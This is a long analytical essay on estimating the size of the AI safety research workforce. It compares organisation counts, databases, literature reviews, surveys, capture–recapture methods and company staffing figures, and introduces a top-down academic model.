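Inflated early figures also make long-run growth look slower. Growth from 56 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 is 27% a year, but if the 2015 figure were 30, it would be 35%. Another reader concluded that safety research was growing more slowly than AI capabilities research, because the 21% growth rate for safety was below the 30 to 40% a year he suggested for capabilities. He may be right, but if the true rate for safety is 30% or more, there may be no difference.

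One reader thought the 2025 curves looked more like an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, than exponential growth. McAleese replied that it was only September, so the year's later foundings were missing. The three closures also flattened the curves by removing 25 FTEs, about as many as the 24 at the five groups founded in 2025. So did the assumption of constant staffing, under which the total can rise only when a new group is founded. If every existing organisation had doubled its safety staff in 2025, the extra people would have appeared in earlier years, and the curve for 2025 would still have been flat.

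### The forecast for 2025

According to McAleese, the 2022 curve gives 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below what he calls the true value of 604. But 604 is his own later estimate, from a longer list, so the comparison shows how closely two of his methods agree and is little evidence of how well he predicted the number of researchers.

The forecast was low mainly because its starting figure was too low. McAleese fitted the 2022 curve to the older version of his table, which has 18 rows and adds up to 237, and did not refit it after his corrections raised the total to 277. At 28% growth a year, the forecast of 484 for 2025 corresponds to about 231 in 2022. Starting from 277, the same rate would have given about 581, 4% below his later count.

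His forecasts for organisations were less accurate. In 2022 he counted about 20 of them and expected 40 by 2029. The 2025 table lists 39 groups that, by his own dates, already existed in 2022. A few of those dates may mark when a professor set up a group rather than when it turned to safety, but the field still seems to have had far more groups in 2022 than he realised. His count of people was closer because most of the groups he missed were small and the "Other" row already included some of their members.

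In the 2022 post, McAleese expected 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 in one passage and by 2030 in another. Starting from 604 in September 2025, the number would reach 1,000 around mid-2028 if it grew 21% a year, and in the second half of 2027 if it grew 30% a year.

### Is the present figure too low?

One commenter argued from McAleese's revisions that the 2025 total is also too low. McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 rose from below 50 in his 2022 data to above 100 in his 2025 data. The commenter noticed that such revisions had always gone upwards, and suggested that this is because McAleese keeps finding people who have been doing safety research for years. If so, he has not yet found everyone doing it now. Based on the size of past revisions, the commenter thought the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or about 900 to 1,200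 technical FTEs.

McAleese answered that he had included more organisations and changed the staffing assumption. Under constant staffing, his old table gives 110 people for 2016 and his new table gives 108, so the longer list added nothing to the 2016 figure and the whole revision came from the new assumption. The commenter's best example is therefore not evidence that McAleese keeps discovering overlooked people.

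The figures for 2022 support the argument better. The 20 older groups that McAleese added in 2025 now have 143 FTEs. If they all had their present staff in 2022 and none of those people were in the "Other" row, the true figure for 2022 would have been 420, 52% above the published 277. If instead all 80 people in "Other" belonged to these groups, it would have been 340, or 23% above. The groups have probably grown since then, which would lower both percentages. If the 2025 count is incomplete to the same degree, the true number is between 740 and 920. This calculation can only include groups that McAleese eventually found, so any researchers he missed both times would add to the total.

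The first 60 rows of McAleese's 2025 table are in order of the dates he gives for the groups, but the last nine are not, presumably because he added them later. Those nine include the Stanford centre and Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, and they have 60 FTEs between them. If he did add them after finishing the rest, one more round of searching raised the total by 11%.

### What a list of organisations leaves out

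The most serious criticism came from the CHAI researcher who corrected the centre's row. He argued in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that McAleese had counted people who work at AI safety organisations rather than people who work on AI safety. In his own area, technical safety research at universities, he knew of much work by groups that do not use the label. He accepted that the method also overcounts, because some employees of safety organisations do other things, but he expected the undercount to be larger.

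McAleese agreed completely. He gave the example of someone who considers herself a language model researcher and splits her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. His table would omit her, although it should include half of her time. He said he might add an "Other" category for such people. The critic replied that he also had in mind researchers who work on safety nearly full-time but do not call themselves safety researchers. Counting fractions of people's time would not add them to the count, because McAleese would first need a way to find them.

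The critic also said that the list left out many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The corrected technical table lists one Chinese group, Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. The non-technical table lists four Chinese organisations. The critic added that "Responsible AI" programmes at American universities might also count, depending on the definition, and asked McAleese to publish his criteria for inclusion. McAleese replied that he had looked for organisations that focused on, or contributed significantly to, research on the safety of artificial general intelligence or related non-technical work. Another reader thought that dozens more organisations did at least some safety work. McAleese had not come across the ones he was told about, and said he would add them.

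The 38 smallest active groups average 3.4 FTEs each, so another 300 researchers would require almost 90 more groups of that size. The world's universities may have that many. But a few large employers could also account for the difference, and several readers found the table's company figures surprisingly low. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30.

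Insiders' corrections go in both directions. The CHAI researcher's figure of 18 is 80% above McAleese's for 2025, while in 2022 a reader thought the CHAI row was too high. The Leverhulme Centre's figure was about four times too large, if its staff member is right. Two or three corrections are too few to estimate an average error, and they aren't a random sample, because people are more likely to write in about organisations they know well. But they show that a guess made from a team page can easily be wrong by a factor of two. As in Hilton's estimate, such errors partly cancel in the total, but omissions do not. Omissions are the main reason to think that 604 is too low, although the five field-building organisations may inflate it.

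### Later figures

McAleese does not seem to have published a third table, and no comparable organisation count for 2026 has appeared. In November 2025, Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that deployed research talent was growing by 25% a year, which falls between McAleese's fitted 21% and the 30% implied by McAleese's two totals. Kidd does not explain how he measured this, and he could mean either people who came through MATS or the whole field. In a reply to a comment that month, he also mentioned about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. McAleese's two tables have 114 rows, and a few organisations appear in both. Kidd did not publish a list, so it is unclear whether he knows of technical groups that McAleese missed or counts more kinds of organisation. Kidd also supplied data for McAleese's table, so their figures are not fully independent.

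The only newer figure is for companies. In the newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She based this on what she calls a rough estimate of AI companies' staffing. McAleese's figure for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined is 90 technical FTEs.

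## Surveys of researchers and lists of people and projects

Lists of individuals, reviews of research projects and questionnaires can in principle include people whom a count of organisations misses, such as independent researchers and academics whose groups aren't labelled as safety groups. But these sources weren't designed to measure the size of the field, and estimating a total from them takes a lot of interpretation.

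### The AI Watch database

Issa Rice started the website AI Watch, the database behind one of Hilton's three estimates, in October 2017. It records positions, meaning one person's role at one organisation. Rice looks for people with public output on AI safety that is new or at least an original summary. This can be an academic paper, a blog post or a substantive comment on someone else's post. He also notes whose names come up in discussions and on lists of workshop participants. He says the site has no firm criteria and that he is "pretty mindlessly just adding things" for now.

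His criteria for inclusion are broad. He includes office managers if their employer works on AI safety. At a company trying to build artificial general intelligence, he lists only the safety staff if he can tell who they are; otherwise he lists everyone. The June 2024 version has 363 people under OpenAI, including Brad Lightcap, then its chief operating officer, whereas McAleese never counted more than 20 technical safety researchers there.

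That version has 9,061 positions, and counts of researchers drawn from it could vary widely. Only 49 positions have the label "technical research", but 8,928 have no subject label. The database gives no end date for 6,172 positions, which might suggest that they are current, but Rice says that dates are hard to find and that he hasn't added many of them. Since 2018 he has also used the database for positions outside AI safety, so some of the 9,061 may be unrelated to the field.

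AI Watch also lists more positions than people. It lists 199 people at two or more organisations, including Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who is listed at ten. Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, is listed at two. Beth Barnes and Elizabeth Barnes, apparently the same person, have separate entries, both at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

Rice says the people missing from the site are mostly independent researchers, former employees and interns. Independent researchers are the people a list of individuals should add to a count by organisation. The site also lists fewer recent positions, with 931 that began in 2021, 534 that began in 2023 and 32 that began in the first half of 2024. This decline almost certainly comes from slower data entry, since McAleese dates 29 of his groups to 2023 or later. Rice says his current funder pays mainly for updates to organisations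 already on the site.

Sorting the site's 155 organisations by sector would give misleading shares. Rice could not separate OpenAI's safety staff from its other staff, so OpenAI's 363 entries would greatly inflate the companies' share.

### The *Shallow review* and its ranges

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in a yearly series and covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025. It divides the field into about 70 "research agendas", each a cluster of papers and people with similar methods or aims. The reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. They collected more than 3,000 links from sources including the Alignment Forum, keyword searches for papers, and all the papers of about 120 known safety researchers.

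For most agendas they estimate the number of FTEs, usually as a range. Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model, has 10–50. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a supervisor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, has 10–100. The review's account of its methods does not explain how the reviewers arrived at these figures, and they give no total. Adding up the 63 agendas that have an estimate gives the following:

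| Part of the review | Agendas with an estimate | Sum of lower ends | Sum of upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (controlling a model's behaviour) | 16 | 311 | 915 |
| White-box safety (studying a model's internals) | 14 | 384 | 934 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 361 | 690 |
| Systems with many agents | 6 | 40 | 65 |
| Using AI to solve alignment | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 12 | 115 |
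| Theory | 8 | 14 | 73 |
| Total | 63 | 1,142 | 2,872 |

The true sum of the upper ends is even higher, because three agendas are estimated at "100+" and the table counts each as 100.

Even the lower total is 89% above McAleese's 604 from a few months earlier, partly because Arb Research allows the same person to appear under several agendas. Two of the interpretability agendas, "pragmatic" and "other", each have 30–60 FTEs, and the same seven names begin both lists. The lists probably cover much the same group, so it adds 60–120 FTEs to the total instead of 30–60. The seven include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the philosopher David Chalmers, neither of whom is a full-time interpretability researcher.

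Counting in FTEs should prevent double counting, but a reviewer with two hours and no inside information can hardly know how a researcher splits their time between two agendas. If the reviewers counted each researcher under two agendas on average, the real range would be about 570 to 1,440, which includes McAleese's figure. Nobody has measured that average, so this range is only an illustration.

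Adding up the low ends and the high ends of the separate estimates, as in McAleese's 2022 range, makes the total range too wide unless all the errors go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the total would probably fall between about 1,850 and 2,150. That total would still count some people twice, so the narrower range would exclude the true number if double counting is common.

The ranges also leave out eleven agendas. Two of these belong to "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model during training to bring its outputs closer to what the developer wants. Arb Research estimates iterative alignment as a whole at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn raw models into products. These company engineers are hard to classify, and including them would add almost as many people as McAleese found in the entire field.

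The review also has some errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, pointed out that the three paper titles listed under its agenda did not exist, although the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique whose web address was an obvious placeholder. The reviewers had used language models to extract details from the links and missed these mistakes when checking the results. The errors are a reason not to rely on any single entry, though wrong titles don't make the staffing figures wrong.

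The reviewers say the field is growing by around 20% a year, but do not show a calculation. The number of links in the review grew much faster, from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers attribute this partly to having searched harder. They do not break down the FTEs by employer. They list the main AI companies separately, without FTE figures, and the researchers at those companies appear again under the agendas.

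### What questionnaires can show

People can report in a questionnaire where they work and how much of their time they spend on safety. In early 2024 AE Studio posted an open invitation on LessWrong to an anonymous questionnaire, *Survey for alignment researchers*, and offered to donate to charity for each eligible response. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report about 125 respondents in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Of these, 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Berg later added that about 80% had funding for their work.

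About 100 funded people therefore answered. If they all described themselves accurately, there were at least that many funded alignment researchers at the time, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how many there were in total. McAleese's two totals imply about 410 technical FTEs in March 2024, which would make the 125 respondents around 30% of the field. The same answers could have come from 125 respondents in a field of 2,000 researchers, where they would be about 6%.

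AE Studio's survey lacks a sampling frame, a complete list of the population from which to draw a sample. With one, a survey can estimate how many people work on safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher picks 500 people at random from a list of 10,000 machine learning authors, all 500 reply, and 20 say they work full-time on safety. That is 4% of the sample, which implies about 400 people on the full list, with a 95% interval of roughly 230 to 570. This method would still miss engineers who never publish, and in practice many people would not reply. But it would include authors who have never heard of LessWrong, whom AE Studio's invitation had little chance of reaching.

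AE Studio's survey asked respondents where they worked, but the question was optional. Berg and colleagues name 24 employers and programmes, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University and Redwood Research, but do not give the number of respondents at each. The list omits Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, which are among the largest groups in McAleese's 2025 table. Their staff may have ignored the survey or left the question blank. Even with exact numbers, the sector shares would describe only people who read LessWrong and chose to respond. Independent researchers are probably more likely to do both than company engineers. Some respondents worried that the standards for who counts as an alignment researcher are unclear.

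AE Studio surveyed the wider effective altruism community at the same time. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gives about 375 respondents across both surveys, which leaves about 250 for the wider one. Adding the alignment researchers in both would risk counting people twice, and nobody can identify the duplicates by name because the alignment survey was anonymous.

The 450 people on McAleese's list for 2021 also come from this wider community, and are 22.5% of its estimated 2,000 highly engaged members. People usually calculate such figures by multiplying the share of survey respondents who work on a problem by the estimated membership, so an error in either number carries over to the result. If people who worked on AI safety were twice as likely as other members to answer the survey, a true share of about 13% would have appeared as 22.5%, and the real number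 would be about 250.

Most other surveys of safety researchers ask about their opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covers what experts think might go wrong with AI and what the safety community should do about it, and *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. These surveys show how far researchers disagree, but their response counts are no better than AE Studio's for measuring the size of the field.

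### Tags, forum posts and guest lists

Public profiles can also identify researchers without a survey. The "AI safety" tag on Google Scholar, for example, can help find academics whom a list of organisations would miss, but it doesn't show how much time they spend on the subject, and someone who changes field may never remove it. Engineers who don't publish often have no profile. Scholar is therefore more useful for finding names to check than for counting researchers.

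McAleese used forum authorship to fill his "Other" row. This method is good at finding independent researchers, who often have nowhere else to publish. It is more likely to miss academics, who usually write for conferences and journals, and company staff, who may need permission to post. A single post is also weak evidence that its author works on safety full-time.

Event attendance depends on whom the organisers invite and who can afford to travel, and guests can include funders, students and policy staff as well as technical researchers. Grant lists are more selective and include people outside the field's usual networks. A reader of Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* suggested checking who received the Future of Life Institute's 2015 safety grants, since several recipients were academics outside effective altruism. But a grant from 2015 is poor evidence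 of what someone works on now.

### Estimating how many people are on no list

Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of a population from two incomplete lists, using a method called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one list has 200 safety researchers, another has 150, and 60 people are on both. (These numbers are invented.) The first list then contains 60 of the 150 people on the second, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the first should contain about 40% of the whole field, so the field has 200 / 0.4 = 500 people. In general, with lists of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people and *m* people on both, the estimate is

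*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

The two lists contain 290 different people between them (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 would be on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other, which is almost certainly false for AI safety. Someone who posts on the Alignment Forum is more likely to go to safety events, join a safety organisation and come to Rice's attention than a robustness researcher at an ordinary computer science department. The same well-connected people therefore tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small.

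The error can be large. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them well connected and 600 not. The first list has 180 of the well-connected people and 20 of the others, and the second has 135 and 15. Even if the lists are independent within each group, one would expect about 61 people to be on both, almost all of them well connected. The formula then gives about 490, less than half the true number, although the lists look nearly the same as in the first example.

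Other errors push the estimate up. If the two lists spell ten of the shared names differently and nobody notices, the overlap falls from 60 to 50 and the estimate rises from 500 to 600. AI Watch would be prone to this, since it gives some OpenAI staff only a first name and an initial. People who have left the field also inflate the estimate if they remain on one list. Using lists that cover different sectors inflates it too. A directory of academics and a set of company staff pages would have almost no one in common, so the formula would give a very large total.

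Separate estimates for each sector could reduce that last problem and would also give the sector shares directly. A third list would help show how strongly the lists depend on one another. However many lists are used, the estimate would still miss people who had no chance of being on any of them, such as company engineers whose names never appear in public. Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI safety researchers.

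## Safety staff inside AI companies

AI companies know which of their engineers work on safety, including those whose names never appear in public. Olson asked several companies for their numbers for her March 2026 column (also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*), but they declined. She then asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count safety staff using public sources.

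The other figures come from a few people. Jan Leike gave the size of his team at OpenAI in two interviews in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described a series of departures there in 2024. McAleese estimated the companies' staff numbers from outside, and one of his readers suggested a correction.

| Company | Date | Safety staff | Who is included | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
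| OpenAI | September 2022 | 20 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |
| OpenAI | Mid-2023 | About 20 | Superalignment team | Leike, team co-head |
| OpenAI | Mid-2023 | Probably over 100 | All alignment work, including human feedback | Leike, team co-head |
| OpenAI | Before the 2024 departures | About 30 | People working on AGI safety | Kokotajlo, former employee |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | Those of the 30 still there | Kokotajlo, former employee |
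| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |
| Anthropic | September 2022 | 15 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Many kinds of safety role | Glass.ai, outsider |
| Google DeepMind | September 2022 | 20 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |
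| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 40 or more | Safety team | A reader of McAleese's post |
| Meta | September 2025 | 5 | Technical FTEs | McAleese, outsider |

Leike's figure of 20 is the most reliable in the table, because he was counting people he managed. His figure for the rest of OpenAI is less exact. McAleese and Glass.ai had no staff lists, but each used one method for several companies, so their figures are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating the size of any one team.

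### Twenty people or several hundred

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan 2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it was unlikely to grow past 100 within the four years.

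In August, an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Leike whether hundreds or thousands of people were working on alignment. He said it depended on how one counted. His own team still had about 20 people, but he said OpenAI probably had more than 100 if one included everyone working on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The two numbers are so far apart partly because OpenAI had reorganised. In 2022 its alignment team had a "practical" half, which worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, and a "scalable" half, which studied problems that only later systems would have. After ChatGPT became a big product, other teams took over the practical work, and the scalable half became the Superalignment team. Leike told Filan that by July 2023 the practical work probably involved more than a hundred people, or even hundreds. An outsider counting only a team with "alignment" in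 its name would have found 20 people and missed everyone doing the practical work.

Counting the human feedback work also changes the field's growth rate. Leike recalled that three or five people at OpenAI had been doing this work two years earlier, so the number had grown at least twentyfold. McAleese's totals suggest that the field grows by 30% a year, or about 70% over two years. Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for human feedback work, as Leike pointed out. If these engineers count as safety researchers, the size of the field will therefore depend partly on chatbot sales.

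The number of researchers is probably closer to 20 than to several hundred. Leike described much of the other work as improving the models and making them into "a really nice product". But some of the people doing that work must have been inventing and testing new methods, so excluding all of them seems too strict.

He particularly wanted to hire machine learning researchers and engineers who had done little work on alignment, which could also lead outsiders to undercount safety staff. Such a recruit has no safety publications and perhaps no presence on the Alignment Forum, so someone counting authors would miss them until their first safety paper came out.

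### The 2024 departures

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after creating it, following the resignations of Sutskever and Leike in May 2024. That August, Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Their work was meant to keep future artificial general intelligence from causing a catastrophe.

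Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI as a governance researcher until April 2024. When he gave his account four months later, he was an open critic of the company but still had friends working on AGI safety there. His account of the departures is fairly well supported. Goldman names 11 of the roughly 14 people who left, including Kokotajlo himself, Leike, Sutskever and the co-founder John Schulman. The starting figure of 30 is harder to check. It equals Leike's forecast for the end of 2023, but Kokotajlo may have been counting a different group, such as one that included governance researchers like himself. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's safety record without giving a number.

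The 16 are the people who stayed, so the figure leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. The company grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. If it hired no new AGI safety staff, their share of the company would have fallen from about 4% to about 1%, more because of OpenAI's growth than because of the departures.

Others broadened Kokotajlo's claim when they repeated it. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left by August. Kokotajlo had referred only to AGI safety, and Goldman noted that others at the company worked on the safety of its current models. If OpenAI still had the 100 or more people Leike had in mind a year earlier, 14 departures would be at most about 14% of them.

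Someone who leaves a company may stay in the field. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in May that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers, and Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August. Such a move changes each company's count but not the total. Kokotajlo added that some people who stayed at OpenAI had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects.

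He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. If he was right, counts based on papers would have fallen even if nobody had resigned. McAleese relied partly on published research, and his figure for OpenAI fell from 20 in 2022 to 15 in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to Kokotajlo's 16, but the two counts are a year apart and exclude different people, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

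### Teams that OpenAI broke up or moved

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several more times, and outsiders can easily mistake a reorganisation for a cut in staff. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, said the company was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams, according to Fortune. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president.

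A month later, OpenAI publicly disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tests whether its models could cause severe or catastrophic harm. The newspaper reported that the team was disbanded in July, and OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The two accounts differ less than they appear to, since both describe staff still working on these risks. In the newspaper's account, as reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), senior staff moved to existing teams to handle preparedness in areas such as cyber and biological threats. The same article quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

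Both sides therefore describe people working on particular risks, but disagree about whether those people still form one team. The number of dangerous-capability researchers at OpenAI would have fallen if some of them took on product work, but not if everyone kept doing the same tests. Neither account gives the numbers needed to tell which happened.

Senior departures are a poor guide to staff numbers for a similar reason. The Financial Times also reported that Heidecke, the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar and the chief futurist Joshua Achiam had all recently left OpenAI. Their departures may reflect a good deal about how the company is run, but a company can replace leaders who leave, or hire many more engineers over the same period.

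### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

McAleese had little confidence in his 2022 figure for Anthropic, so the rise from 15 to 40 is uncertain. When a reader questioned whether his 2025 figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low, he agreed that he might have underestimated both because the companies had been growing rapidly.

Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic, 119, is about three times as high, but Anthropic still objected to it. The company told Olson that the figure "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as their day job, and that safety was part of all its key teams. Anthropic could settle the first claim by giving its number of full-time safety staff. But if safety work is spread across teams, any headcount is hard to interpret. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 119 full-time safety staff and another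 1,000 people who spend a tenth of their time on safety. It has 219 full-time equivalents, but its headcount could defensibly be 119 or 1,119. Anthropic has an interest in a high figure because its reputation depends on safety, although that doesn't make its objection wrong.

Anthropic has also lost senior safety staff. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February. One was Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team.

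The reader who suggested a figure of 40 or more for Google DeepMind did not say how they knew. If they were right, McAleese's estimate of 30 was too low by at least a quarter. But the reader may have meant everyone on the safety team, including managers and other staff whom McAleese would not count as technical. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Olson that the company had "an extensive team" contributing to safety. Olson puts the company's workforce at about 4,000, so 30 to 40 people would be at most 1% of it.

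McAleese's estimate of five people at Meta can't include everyone there who works on making models safe. A company that releases general-purpose models needs people to train them to refuse harmful requests and to test whether they do, and five would be very few for that work. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of how many people at Meta do the kind of research that appears on the Alignment Forum. Glass.ai covered xAI but not Meta. Olson gives no separate figure for xAI, which did not answer her emails.

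### How Glass.ai reached 373

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson writes in Mint that this work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. The firm identified 373 people whom she describes as working full-time on safety, which is at most 3.4% of the companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

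Glass.ai tried to count generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Bounty participants are rarely employees and seldom work full-time for one company, so including them raises the percentage. Missing employees who have no public profile, or whose profile doesn't mention safety, lowers it. Olson accepts that the count probably misses some relevant staff, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her it was too low. OpenAI said it had "large and growing" safety teams, but none of the three companies gave its own number.

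The 3.4% also depends on counting salespeople, lawyers and recruiters among the 11,000 employees. If half of all employees were technical and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up 6.8% of technical employees. Olson's column does not separate technical staff from the rest, so it does not show how companies divide their research effort.

McAleese's 2025 figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic add up to 85. If those teams had grown at 30% a year, they would have had about 97 people by March 2026, so six months of growth explains little of the gap between 85 and Glass.ai's 373. xAI's staff account for some of the rest, but most of it probably comes from the wider range of jobs that Glass.ai included and from researchers McAleese missed. The gap is proportionally larger outside Anthropic: Glass.ai found 254 people at the other three companies, while McAleese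 had 45 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is possibly because companies with very large consumer products need more people to protect users, and McAleese would not count most of them.

Olson thinks the numbers show a disturbing imbalance between work on safety and work on making models more powerful. The numbers support the claim that safety staff are a small minority, but they are weaker evidence about how much the companies achieve. To show how few people companies assign to work they advertise heavily, Olson notes that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses to guide the behaviour of its model Claude, and that roughly a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein-folding work that led to a Nobel Prize. These examples also show that a very small team can produce important research.

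She also takes the companies' refusal to give figures as a sign that safety may not be their priority. That inference seems weak, since she says in the same column that they are also secretive about how they develop their models and what data they use.

### Which jobs count as safety

A company can have 15 safety researchers by one definition and 200 by another. The numbers below are invented, but the kinds of work are typical of a frontier company.

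| Kind of work | Staff | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | 15 | 15 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 15 | 30 |
| Safeguards (training models to refuse harmful requests, building filters) | 60 | 90 |
| Monitoring accounts for misuse | 40 | 130 |
| Security | 50 | 180 |
| Policy | 20 | 200 |

McAleese would probably count the first 30 people and a few of those working on safeguards, since his 2025 table covers research on jailbreaks. Glass.ai would count many more, because it included people who keep AI tools secure.

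The first two rows clearly belong in a count of technical safety researchers. Safeguards staff are harder to classify, since only some of them invent or study methods. Anthropic's safeguards work includes a research team, so leaving out such a department altogether would exclude real researchers. Policy staff are not technical, and people who monitor accounts for misuse mostly do investigative work, though they may prevent more harm this year than anyone in the first row.

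Security engineers are the hardest to classify. A thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards, so an engineer who protects the model from theft may well be preventing a catastrophe. But much of the engineer's work would be the same at a bank. A count of safety staff would include the engineer if it were based on the purpose of the work, but probably not if it were based on the content.

Suppose a company with 119 safety staff, Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic, moves 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If all of those jobs count as safety, its safety staff more than doubles, to 269. If only security counts, and 50 of the engineers go there, the total rises 42% to 169. Under McAleese's definition, the total would probably not change. Privacy work would count under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, but it does little to reduce the risk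 of extinction. "Reliability" could mean keeping a website running or making a model behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, and only the second is close to safety research. The move might make the company's products much safer without adding anyone to its alignment research.

The line between research on future systems and work on present ones also shifts. Leike wanted his team's methods to help align GPT-5, because that would show whether they worked. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people working on AGI safety. A researcher can therefore spend one year on a method for future systems and the next fitting it to a product, so whether they still count as a researcher depends on when the count takes place.

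### Computing power and AI labour

Headcounts leave out how much computing power a team has. OpenAI promised the Superalignment effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, including what it had ordered but not yet received. Leike thought this might exceed every other investment in alignment combined. His team of about 20 people was less than 3% of the company's staff, so its promised share of computing power was about seven times its share of staff. The team may not have used all the computing power it was promised, and OpenAI dissolved it within a year.

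Headcount will become a worse measure of research capacity as AI systems do more of the research. In 2023, Leike told Filan that his team could stay small because it would have "millions of virtual people", meaning AI systems trained to do alignment research. If AI does a fraction *a* of the tasks and people's time is the only limit, each person gets 1/(1 − *a*) times as much done. At 99% automation, a team of 30 would do the work of 3,000 unaided researchers, and at 99.9% the work of 30,000. The real gain would be smaller if people had to check the results, and Leike did not think they could check that much work in detail. Running so many AI researchers also takes a great deal of computing power, so thirty researchers at a company that has it could do far more than thirty at a university that does not.

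## Estimates from academic field size and published papers

Lists of safety organisations miss some academics, and staff figures from companies don't help to find them. People have tried two other methods. One is a top-down model, which multiplies the number of academics in AI by the fraction of their work thought to be relevant to safety. The other is to search the published literature for safety papers and note where their authors work.

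### Leech's top-down model

In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, published the top-down model that Hilton adapted to get the mean of 580 technical FTEs. He argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the effective altruism movement was underestimating the field because it left out research by people outside the movement. To avoid counting anyone twice, he classed MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers as "EA safety", and modelled only the rest of academia.

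The model starts with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who work on AI. Leech multiplied this by SR, the share of their work that is relevant to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI):

SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
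- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

The first term covers capabilities work that also helps with safety. Leech's example is robustness, because noise that reliably breaks a system is a problem for both its performance and its safety. The second term covers people who work directly on short-term safety.

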